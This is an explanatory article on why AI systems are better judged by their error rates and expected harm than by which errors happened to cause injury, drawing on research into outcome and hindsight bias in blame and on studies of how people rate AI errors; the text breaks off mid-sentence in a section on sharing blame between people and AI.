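# Judging AI systems by error rates rather than by which errors happened to cause harm

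## How chance comes between an AI error and harm

When an AI system makes a mistake, whether anyone gets hurt often depends on circumstances that neither the system nor its makers control. Anyone judging the system, such as an evaluator, accident investigator or court, must decide whether to focus on the mistake itself, how often the system makes mistakes like it, or the harm that happened to follow.

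A driverless train might have a camera on the front and a program whose only job is to mark every person in the picture. One morning the program misses a man standing well back from the platform edge, and he boards the train when it pulls in. The next morning it misses a man of the same build, in the same light, who has climbed down onto the track. The program has failed in the same way both times, but people find it hard to rate the two failures alike. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) told participants that a simulated detector could only find people and could not judge danger. They still rated it far lower when the person it missed was in the train's path.

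### From the error to the injury

An error is an output or action that fails the system's standard, whether or not anyone gets hurt. What counts as an error therefore depends on where engineers set the standard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a camera system that must recognise an airport sign while an aircraft taxis. The system sees the sign in many images and confirms it only after detecting it in enough of them, so a miss in a single image may not matter. The requirement applies to the whole taxi operation. Fewer than 2 operations in 10,000 may end without the system confirming the sign, a limit that comes from a safety analysis of the larger system.

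An AI error injures someone only if other things also go wrong. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 real cases, calls the events that lead from the deployment of an AI system to the damage a "chain of harm". On the railway, the chain starts when the program misses a person. The train hits that person only if they are in its path and whatever should have caught the miss, such as a second sensor or a remote supervisor, also fails. How badly they are hurt then depends on the train's speed and on luck.

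The developer has most control over the first of these steps and very little over where people stand. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, quantify the difference for a slow driverless freight train. They want to prevent the system from signalling "no obstacle" when there is one. They assume that an obstacle, or a view too poor to use, turns up twice in 24 hours, and that a single image recogniser misses it 4% of the time. Their design pairs two recognisers and treats the track as blocked if either detects something, so a pair misses only when both do, with probability 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. At two obstacles a day, that makes about 1.3 dangerous misses in 10,000 hours, more than a thousand times their accepted limit of one in 10 million hours. So they install three such pairs and have the train brake as soon as the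 pairs disagree. A dangerous miss then requires all six recognisers to miss together, and the rate falls to about 3.4 in 10 billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the recognisers fail independently, so the design calls for recognisers of different kinds and a statistical test of their independence.

All of that engineering leaves the number of obstacles at two a day, but the railway can reduce that number. Gleirscher and colleagues note that engineers can neglect unexpected obstacles on lines with platform screen doors and secured tracks. A recogniser that misses 4% of obstacles would do almost no harm there.

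Safeguards are harder to assign to one party, especially where the safeguard is a person. Hoffmann describes an American investigation of driver-assistance systems that found many crashes in which the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. The driver was there to catch the error, but the design left no time to do it. In another of Hoffmann's cases, a testing company's voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the English exams as possible fraud. Two members of staff checked each flagged exam and still declared more than half of them invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on the results.

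Chance plays little part when only a few steps separate an error from harm. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, software errors produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of them, and a wrong figure led more or less directly to the wrong care. Harm can also arise without an error, when a system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm", and counting errors will not detect it.

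A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. If the man on the track jumps clear in time, the error is clearly a near miss. The man on the platform is a more doubtful case. He was never in danger where he stood, so whether the program's failure "could have" hurt him depends on how far from that spot we are willing to imagine him. People who collect reports draw the line in different places. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts an event as an incident if only surrounding circumstances prevented the harm, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, use "incident" only for actual harm and classify near misses as "hazards".

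Most errors seem to cause no harm, at least in fields that keep records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows yet whether the proportions will be similar for AI systems.

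### Expected harm

The error rate is the number of errors divided by the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the system could have erred, measured for example in miles driven or scans read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents, which leaves out exposure, depends on how widely people use a system, how often its use does harm, and how readily people report that harm, so a more harmful system can look just like a more popular one.

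Expected harm combines the error rate with what tends to follow an error:

expected harm per use = error rate × chance that an error does harm × size of the harm

The last two factors depend largely on the surroundings. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. Moving the same plant to a desert would reduce the expected harm without any change to the plant itself.

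Suppose 1,000 operators each run the same AI system a million times a year under the same conditions. On average, the system errs once in 10,000 uses, and one error in 200 injures someone. Each operator should expect 100 errors a year (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) and half an injury (100 ÷ 200). If we assume for illustration that an injury costs $100,000 on average, the expected harm is $50,000 per operator per year, or five cents per use.

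No operator can have half an injury, of course. For rare events that occur independently, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k of them when the average is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 0.5 and k = 0, this is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. So of the 1,000 identical operators, roughly 607 report no injuries in the year, 303 report one, 76 report two and 14 report three or more. A journalist comparing one of the 14 with one of the 607 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first was dangerous and the second safe. Error counts are a steadier guide because errors are much more common than injuries. If the operators caught every error, about 96% of them would count between 80 and 120.

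The 61% figure depends on the injuries being independent. If they always came in pairs, with the average unchanged, about 78% of operators would have no injuries that year and the rest would have at least two each. A software fault that caused several vehicles to err at the same spot could produce such clusters.

The "one in 200" also needs care because it is an average over every kind of error the system makes. Someone lying on a railway track is in far more danger than someone standing on a platform, and the unusual posture may also make that person harder to recognise. If a detector fails mostly on people like that, where the missed person is becomes partly a property of the detector and not just the developer's bad luck. An evaluator who suspects this should calculate the product separately for each kind of error and add the results, since two detectors with the same overall error rate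 can differ considerably in expected harm.

Process-based assessment means judging a system or its makers by their conduct and the known risk, regardless of what happened afterwards, so all 1,000 operators get the same mark. Outcome-based assessment means judging by the results, which puts 393 operators below the other 607. Someone assessing the process has to find errors that nobody complained about and estimate how dangerous they were, while someone assessing outcomes can start from known injuries but has to show that the system caused them. Definitions of an AI incident divide along similar lines. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish cause-based definitions, which identify events by what went wrong in the system, from effects-based ones, which identify them by the harm they did or could have done. With enough exposure, the gap between process-based and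 outcome-based assessment narrows. Together, the 1,000 operators would record about 500 injuries, and luck would usually change that total by only a few per cent.

### Four questions about the same error

After an AI error, people tend to ask four questions at once: how good the system is, who is to blame, who should pay, and what should be fixed. How much chance should count may differ between these questions. Someone can ignore luck when grading the system and still think it should affect who pays.

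The system is equally good for all 1,000 operators, because they run the same system under the same conditions. One operator's injury count for one year is weak evidence of how good it is. Blame is more contentious. An operator with three injuries took no more risk than an operator with none, which seems a strong reason to blame them equally. But few people would feel the same about both, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether it is a mistake to feel differently.

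Who should pay for injuries is a separate question, because an injured person has a hospital bill whether or not anyone was careless. On the figures above, the bills average $50,000 per operator, but 607 operators have none and each of the others has injuries costing at least $100,000. The law can leave the cost with the victim, move it to the operator or the developer, or use insurance to spread it among them all. One can favour any of these rules without believing that the unlucky operators behaved worse.

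The miss on the platform may be as useful for repairing the system as the miss on the track, since the same defect could have caused both. An engineer with limited time would still want to know which defects tend to cause misses near the track.

A dispute over Waymo's driverless cars shows that errors can be judged dangerous even when they cause no harm. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. The department still called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's own figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless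 miles, show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

These positions are compatible. Waymo's figure measures outcomes over a very large number of miles, and it bears on how good the cars are overall. The department was acting on errors that had done no harm, and it was concerned about a particular defect. Similar incidents in May had led to corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones. The ban stays until Waymo can show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles behind its figure may have been driven by a system that no longer exists.

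Aviation rules separate fixing errors from assigning blame. Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization requires investigators to look into near misses on a no-blame principle, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites it as a precedent for AI. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because someone who expects a fine for reporting an error has good reason to keep quiet.

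## Outcome bias: why the same decision looks worse after a bad result

An incident reviewer usually hears about the one operator who had an injury, not the many who ran the same system without one. The reviewer then has to judge that operator's choices while knowing how they turned out. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1960s and found that people tend to rate the same decision as worse after a bad result than after a good one. Outcome bias means giving a result too much weight when judging the decision that led to it. Much of the outcome bias in judgements of blame seems to come from hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened.

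### A heart operation that succeeds or fails

Baron and Hershey ran the best-known experiments on outcome bias in 1988. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 cases of medical decisions. The researchers varied who made the decision and whether it turned out well, and kept everything else the same. The students gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well, although they indicated that results should not affect the rating. The sample was small, and because each student saw both good and bad endings, some remembered the rating they had given to the matching case and repeated it.

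In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people. They used one of the original cases and gave each person only one ending. In it, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his doctor decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails.

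On those figures, the operation looks like a reasonable bet, whether or not the man survives it. Without it, he can expect ten more years, with the pain. If we take 70 as the life expectancy of those who survive the surgery, he can expect 13.8 more years with it (0.92 × 15).

Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the doctor had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. On average, people did not condemn the decision to operate when the operation failed, but they rated it much lower. They also disagreed far more about failures than about successes.

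Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. For the doctor, a gap of 1.36 points and a spread of about 1.25 give a d of 1.1. For the patient, d is 0.77. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.1 would mean that about 78% of the time, a random person who read about a success would rate the doctor higher than a random person who read about a failure, compared with 50% if the outcome had no effect. Baron and Hershey's own figures for the two comparisons were lower, at 0.53 and 0.21, but values of d from such different designs are hard to compare.

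These gaps show a bias only if the outcome should not count. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, and 44 answered "definitely not" or "probably not". Those 44 still rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64). With so few people, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The result is still good evidence of a bias, because these participants followed a standard they themselves rejected.

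The other participants are harder to classify. The average answer to the same question was above 4 on a five-point scale, so most people thought the outcome should count. Some of them may have been thinking of the outcomes the doctor could expect beforehand, which nobody would want to ignore. Any who meant the actual result were following their own standard but breaking Baron and Hershey's.

Neither experiment included a group that heard no result, so we can't tell whether people rate a decision higher after a success, lower after a failure, or both. The replication also used a single story. But Aiyer and colleagues cite similar findings from outside medicine. Basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was too narrow to be very informative. Peer reviewers each received one of two versions of a manuscript, identical except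 for the results, and those who received the version with positive results were more likely to recommend it.

### The same hospital incident, with and without a death

Incident investigators might be less prone to outcome bias than the public, since judging past errors is their job. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested this with 212 people: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each read about three hospital incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose) and what an investigation had found. The researchers kept the events and their causes the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Participants rated each incident on five-point scales and chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

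| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of staff (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability of the incident (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Members of the public choosing a punitive recommendation | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff choosing one | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Experts choosing one | 15% | 12% | 24% |

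The shift in responsibility ratings is real but small, about a quarter of a point between the mildest result and a death. The public rated staff responsibility at 3.67 on average, while experts without a clinical background rated it at 2.66, a difference about four times as large. Small effects are common in this field. Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis found average correlations of only 0.08 between the severity of an outcome and judgements of responsibility, and 0.17 between severity and blame.

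Ratings of avoidability did not change at all across the three versions. In every version someone gave the wrong dose, so even participants who read that the patient was unharmed were judging the incident in hindsight, which may make bad events seem more predictable. Lea and colleagues suggest that this may be why everyone rated the incidents as highly avoidable, though they did not test the idea.

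The result most affected whether people wanted an investigation. Lea and colleagues argue that the opportunity to learn was the same in each version, because only chance determined whether the patient was unharmed or died. They also point out that small biases can add up over an investigation, since the result may influence whether to investigate, whom to hold responsible and what to recommend.

The experts held staff less responsible overall and tended to choose recommendations that were more likely to improve safety. But a death still roughly doubled the share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation. That increase, from five or six experts to ten, is too small to show that experts react more strongly than the public, whose share rose by about a third, but it gives no reason to think that experts are immune. Participants had answered a social media advert and read short summaries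 alone, whereas a team often investigates a serious hospital incident.

### From a known harm to blame

A bad result could affect blame directly, as a gut reaction to a death, or indirectly, by changing what people believe about the situation. Kneer and Machery (2019) tried to find out which in *No luck for moral luck*. In their main story, a mother fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand next to it and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. She returns to find him drowned in one version and standing where she left him in the other.

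In one of their experiments, 566 people each read one version. Those who read about the drowning rated the mother's action as more wrong than those who read the happy ending did (6.00 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale). They also put the chance of an accident higher, at 59% on average against 47%, and agreed more strongly that she should have believed an accident was likely (5.72 against 5.18). The two groups hardly differed in their ratings of what she actually knew or believed.

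This is a judgement of negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, given what they could have known beforehand. Kneer and Machery propose that a known harm leads to blame through a chain of such judgements:

known harm → higher perceived chance of harm → more perceived negligence → more blame

A reader who learns that the child drowned comes to see drowning as having been likely. A careful parent would have noticed a likely danger, so the mother seems careless and therefore more to blame. These steps are reasonable except for the first, in which the reader lets the drowning change their estimate of how likely it was beforehand. Some researchers defend even that step as a rational use of evidence.

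Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found the same pattern with a different story. Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. The 169 participants rated a flood as more likely (d = 0.66) when the story ended in one, and they rated Ms Russel as more negligent (0.61), more blameworthy (0.70) and more deserving of punishment (1.18).

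The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate factors. Once they allowed for perceived negligence and for whether Ms Russel had good reason to expect no flood, the flood no longer had a significant effect on blame. For punishment, the factors that mattered were perceived negligence and the perceived chance of a flood, but they accounted for only about a third of the effect. The other two-thirds seemed to be a direct response to the deaths. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a junction while testing a car, about three-quarters of the effect on punishment seemed direct. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that outcomes may affect punishment so much because people want it to do more than express blame, for example to deter others.

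Nobes and his co-authors tested the role of negligence more directly, by changing how careful the person had been. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, used a story about a driver named Cynthia who drives through a big pile of leaves at the roadside because her younger brother asks her to. The pile hides either some sticks or two children, who die. The researchers described her as careful or negligent, or gave no information about how careful she was. They ran two studies with about 340 people each, and in the second study:

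- when she was careful and killed the children, 17.5% of participants sent her to jail;
- when she was negligent and hit only sticks, nobody did;
- when she was negligent and killed the children, 83% did, and more than a quarter of the participants chose a sentence of over ten years.

Most people therefore wanted severe punishment only when there was both carelessness and harm. Blame, by contrast, depended mainly on how negligent Cynthia seemed, and the children's deaths mattered mostly because they made her seem more negligent.

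People who learned nothing about how careful Cynthia had been blamed her about as much as people who learned that she had been negligent. They seem to have assumed she was careless. If an accident report leaves out a developer's reasonable precautions, readers may likewise assume that the developer took none.

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (2023), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin used an older story in which a man hears noises upstairs and kills someone he takes for a burglar. The victim is either a burglar or the man's daughter's boyfriend. Participants gave the man about two points more punishment, on a scale from 0 to 10, when he had killed the boyfriend. Perceived negligence accounted for about 1.7 of those points, and the small remainder could have been due to chance. The other experiments found a strong direct effect of outcome on punishment,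 but in this one both endings involved a death. When the burglar escaped unharmed in a further experiment, the direct effect appeared.

Mediation analysis cannot prove whether people judge negligence or blame first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues think that people often condemn someone because of the result and then rate the person as negligent to justify it. The experiments with Cynthia are some evidence against this, since blame changed when the researchers changed how careless she was. Kneer and Skoczeń found better evidence by telling participants how likely the flood had been. The deaths were as shocking as before, so people who condemn first would still have had a reason to call Ms Russel negligent. But the gap in negligence ratings shrank from 0.61 to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the gap in blame remained, at 0.38, so people may also blame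 the unlucky a little more just because of the result.

### Comparing the lucky and the unlucky case

Most of these effects shrink when the same person judges both cases. Kneer and Machery gave 95 people both versions of the bath story, and 87% blamed the two mothers equally. In another story, a toymaker uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead, and either three children die or none do. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed the lucky and the unlucky toymaker equally. Fewer people chose equal punishment (64% for the mothers and 55% for the toymakers).

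A direct comparison probably keeps the outcome from changing how likely people think the accident was. Readers who see both mothers can easily tell that they did the same thing in the same situation, so they have no reason to rate an accident as likelier for one of them. In the flood story, about 80% of the people who compared two farmers gave them the same chance of a flood, to within five percentage points. If the chance was the same, the farmers were equally negligent, and there is no reason to blame one more than the other.

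Kneer and Machery conclude that outcome bias in blame is a mistake that doesn't reflect what people believe about blame. They compare it to misreading "The old man the boat", which looks ungrammatical until one sees that "man" is the verb. If they are right, the philosophers' dispute is about a reaction that most of us drop once we think about it. However, many people do seem to believe that punishment should depend partly on the result.

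This conclusion needs some caution because participants who see two stories that differ only in their endings can guess what the researchers are testing, and may give equal ratings to look consistent. The effect also does not always disappear. When people compared the two farmers, a medium-sized gap in blame remained (0.49, compared with 0.70 among people who saw only one farmer) because a minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more. Baron and Hershey's students also saw both kinds of ending and still rated the failures lower.

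Reviewers rarely get to compare the same decision after a good result and a bad one. They see only the accident, because nobody files a report when an operator acts the same way and no harm follows.

### Judges and jurors

Courts face the same difficulty. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) note that the legal test is whether a defendant took reasonable care given what they knew before the injury, but the court always judges this after the harm has occurred. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes a mock-jury experiment on whether a city should have hired bridge tenders for the winter in case of a flood. Of the people who had to decide before the winter, 24% thought the city should hire them, compared with 56.9% of those who knew an accident had followed. Some mock jurors also received instructions meant to counter hindsight bias, but these did not help.

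Professional judges are trained and practiced in setting aside what they should not consider. In 2016, the psychologist Aileen Oeberst and the legal scholar Ingke Goeckenjan tested whether this protects them from hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* covers the experiment in detail. They gave 84 German judges a criminal case but told only some of them the outcome. The judges who knew the outcome rated the harm as more foreseeable and found negligence more often. The difference in foreseeability accounted for the difference in negligence findings, as Kneer and his co-authors also found among the public.

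The two groups of judges did not differ, however, when Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would occur. The researchers think the question may have been too vague, because judges who knew the outcome would have had it in mind while the others had to guess. Another possibility is that hindsight mainly affects how likely a particular accident seems, and has less effect on how dangerous the conduct seems in general. The judges were young, averaging 31 years old with one to eight years of trial experience, and they all read the same case.

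More careful thought may not reduce hindsight bias, which Oeberst and Goeckenjan attribute to effortful reasoning about causes. People who want to understand why something happened look for earlier facts that pointed towards it and give little weight to facts that pointed elsewhere. An investigator who builds a detailed account of an accident does this too, and each warning sign in the account makes the accident seem more foreseeable.

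People who expect biased judges may change their behaviour in advance. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, model auditors who know that a court tends to overestimate the likelihood that they fell short of due care. These auditors will probably do more checking than is worthwhile. In the model, capping damages or making auditors liable only for gross negligence generally doesn't solve the problem efficiently.

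### Three ways to reduce the bias

If blame rises because the perceived chance of harm rises, then holding that chance steady should reduce the bias. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways to do this, first with the flood story and then with the story about the speeding driver.

The researchers asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood before learning what happened, hoping that people would stick to their first answer. Another group read both possible endings before learning which had occurred, so that they had the alternative in mind. A third group read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. Within each group, some people learned that the season had passed without harm and others that people had died, and the researchers measured the gap between their ratings. The table gives these gaps for the flood story as values of d, where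 a smaller value means that the result influenced ratings less.

| Rating | No remedy | Estimating the chance first | Imagining the other result | Expert states the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | not significant | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | not significant | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

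Estimating the chance of harm before learning the result was the least effective method. When the researchers combined the data from both stories, it had not significantly reduced the effect of the result on blame, negligence or the perceived chance of harm, though it did reduce the effect on punishment. People seem to revise the estimate they gave a minute earlier once they know the ending. The method would also be hard to use in court, where jurors usually know about the harm from the start.

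Imagining the other result worked much better. In a second group that read only one ending, the gaps were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment. Compared with that group, imagining the alternative cut the blame gap by about half and the punishment gap by almost two-thirds. For the speeding driver, the blame gap disappeared. Oeberst and Goeckenjan also regard this kind of exercise, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", as one of the most effective measures against hindsight bias. They add that nobody has tested it on judges deciding criminal negligence, and wonder how a court would make sure that judges did it.

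Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that giving people an expert's estimate of the risk worked best. It clearly did for the perceived chance of a flood, where the gap between judgments after good and bad results almost vanished. The evidence is weaker for blame and punishment. In the flood story, the expert's estimate roughly halved both gaps, which is no better than imagining the other result. For the speeding driver, it reduced the gap in blame only from 0.52 to 0.40 and the gap in punishment from 1.45 to 1.12, while imagining the other result eliminated the gap in blame and cut the gap in punishment to 0.91. No one has tested the two methods together, although a court or review board could easily use both.

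More than half of the people who read the expert's figure still rated the chance of a flood above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń take this to mean the remedy could work even better if the number were harder to overlook. None of the remedies removed the effect on punishment, as one would expect if many people think punishment should depend partly on the result.

For an AI system, the equivalent of the expert's 5% would be the error rate multiplied by the chance that an error does harm. A reviewer with records of how the system performed before the accident could state that number, but a reviewer without them would have to guess it in hindsight. The number must also be right. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose the expert carefully because the expert's estimate influences jurors so strongly.

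Experts can also have hindsight bias if they estimate the risk after learning what happened. As a partial solution in cases such as medical malpractice, Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving the expert only the information the defendant had at the time. They concede that this would be impossible in a highly publicized case.

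## How people judge the errors of AI systems

Most experiments on outcome bias ask people to judge other people, such as a surgeon, a mother or a farmer. People might judge AI errors differently, because a program cannot be careless in the way a parent can, and there is usually a developer, operator or user to blame instead. To test whether outcomes also bias judgements of AI, researchers would have to describe the same AI error to two groups and change only what happened afterwards. Very few studies have done this. Most studies of AI errors vary something else, such as how dangerous the situation was, how autonomous the AI was, or how carefully a doctor read a scan.

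### Missed people on and off the track

Müller simulated a safety audit of a person detector for driverless trains. In each of three experiments, 33 laypeople watched 48 sequences of ten still images from railway stations and a shunting yard. Red highlights marked the people the AI had supposedly detected. There was no real AI, and Müller placed the highlights by hand to control who went undetected. After each sequence, participants answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in writing. An introductory video had told them that the AI only detected people and could not judge danger.

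In the first experiment, the AI's average rating was 95 when it highlighted everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see (for example, far away, partly hidden or lying down), and about 54 when it missed people in plain sight. But where the missed person was affected the ratings most. The table shows the average ratings for the hard-to-see misses.

| Position of the missed person | Less than 40 m from the train | 40–80 m | More than 80 m |
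|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Clear of it | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

Someone close to the train also looks bigger in the picture, so participants may have found the nearer misses harder to excuse. Size cannot explain the whole pattern, because at every distance the AI scored 20 to 32 points lower when the missed person was in the train's path. Distance also mattered about twice as much on the track (26 points) as off it (13 points), as you would expect if participants were considering whether the train could still stop. The comparison is imperfect because people on the track were often doing different things from people beside it, and 48 sequences are too few to balance out all such differences.

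Müller found much the same with two new groups. The second experiment replaced the obvious misses with false alarms, in which the AI highlighted an object such as a safety vest. Participants rated the hard-to-see misses 38.3 when the person was close by on the track and 80.1 when the person was far away and off the track. In the third experiment, the corresponding ratings were 44.8 and 84.9, or 42.0 and 79.2 if the AI also raised a false alarm in the same sequence. Participants in the second experiment rated false alarms better than misses overall (78.8 against 65.3), but differences in danger seem to explain much of this gap too. The two kinds of error received about the same ratings when the person or object was off the track and at least 40 metres away.

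Participants' ratings depended only partly on how often the AI erred. In the first experiment, the average rating was 69 when the AI missed someone in two of the ten images and 56 when it missed someone in three. The rating then stopped falling, and a detector that missed someone in all ten images still scored 58. Someone judging by error rate would see a big difference between failing in 30% of images and failing in all of them. A few bad images also seem to lower people's opinion of a whole sequence disproportionately. When Müller had participants rate every image separately, the ratings averaged 74.5 for the hard-to-see misses and 69.0 for the obvious ones, well above the 66.2 and 53.9 that the same people gave to whole sequences.

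The participants were arguably biased, because they did not answer the question they had been given. The AI's job was to highlight everyone, so missing a person far from the rails was as much a failure as missing one on them. Müller thinks that participants replaced the task of detecting people with the larger task of avoiding collisions.

However, missing a person on the rails adds more to the expected harm, so anyone deciding whether to let a train run should care more about that error. Participants may therefore have given a reasonable answer to a more important question. Müller suggests that developers could aim for AI that works more like these participants, who did not separate seeing a person from seeing that the person was in danger.

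However, the ratings were crude estimates of risk. Participants wrote a lot about where people were, but fewer than 1% of their explanations mentioned what those people might do next. Train drivers predict this from movement and body language, and they would worry about someone who is off the track but walking towards it.

A bigger problem arises if the rating is meant to describe the detector, because the rating also depends on the footage. Suppose two auditors test the same detector on different footage, and it misses one hard-to-see person in every sequence. In the first auditor's footage, half of the missed people are close by on the track and the rest are far away and off it. In the second auditor's footage, only a tenth are on the track. Using the averages from Müller's first experiment, the detector would score about 59 with the first auditor and 77 with the second, even though it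 failed equally often. The auditors could avoid this by using the same footage, or by counting the misses first and weighting them by danger in a separate step.

Professional auditors might give different ratings. Müller expects AI experts to pay more attention to what the detector can do, and thinks railway experts might focus even more on danger. Müller also doubts that training would make either group immune to bias.

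Müller varied what was at stake, but participants never learned what happened after a miss, so none of this is outcome bias. A test of outcome bias would present the same miss in two versions, one in which the train stops in time and one in which it hits the person.

### A robot that gets lucky

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports a test of this kind, although its robot takes a risk with a chemical rather than misreading a picture. Kneer also co-wrote the studies of the careless mother and the flooded farm. In the story, a robot called Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis does the same thing in both versions of the story. In one, rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. In the other, the season is dry and many people suffer serious health problems.

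Each of the 513 participants read one of 12 versions of a scenario involving pollution and rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not.

Knowledge affected blame the most. Participants blamed Jarvis much more for polluting the water knowingly, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. If the employee or the company had not known about the pollution, participants blamed them more when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, which is the usual effect of outcomes on blame. But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill, which Stuart and Kneer call the "inverse outcome effect".

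The result surprised them, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Only 181 people read about the robot, about 45 per version. Researchers usually treat a difference as real if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.047 for the robot that knew about the pollution and 0.078 for the one that did not. In an experiment with so many comparisons, chance could easily produce results like these. The evidence is much stronger for a more modest claim, that a bad outcome affects blame differently for a robot than for a person or a company (p < 0.001).

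Stuart and Kneer think people may be trying to avoid a "responsibility gap", where something terrible has happened and nobody can answer for it. On this account, once people have fallen ill, participants want to find a human who will take responsibility, and blaming the robot would get in the way. If no one is hurt, they don't need to find anyone, so they can blame the robot as freely as they would blame a person. Participants also tended to think the robot knew less about the pollution when the pollution had caused illness, which fits this account.

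In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer offered two other explanations. Blame may be a way of teaching, in which case people might correct the robot when its error happens to cause no harm but blame the human behind it when someone is harmed. Or people may want to make an example of someone, and unplugging one robot does not warn the others. All of these explanations imply that blame moves to a human when there is harm. But the questions were only about Jarvis, so we can't tell whether participants blamed the robot's owner more when people fell ill.

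Other evidence suggests the opposite. In a 2020 study by Hong, cited by Stuart and Kneer, people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the difference grew with the amount of harm. If people generally excused machines after bad results, the difference should have shrunk. Stuart and Kneer report a proposed explanation, which is roughly that participants may feel some sympathy for the human driver because they can easily imagine themselves driving a car.

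The inverse outcome effect would be worth replicating because it could distort training. Stuart and Kneer point out that some AI systems will learn from what people tell them, and that people often express disapproval as blame. If users blame a robot less when a risk it takes hurts someone, their feedback could teach it to take more dangerous risks.

### Sharing blame between people and AI

The closest thing to a later test comes from research on teams. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, told 602 people about a bank employee who processes loan applications with either an AI system or a second employee. In the scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made an error but did not establish which of the two was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between them, with 100 meaning that the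 first employee was entirely responsible.

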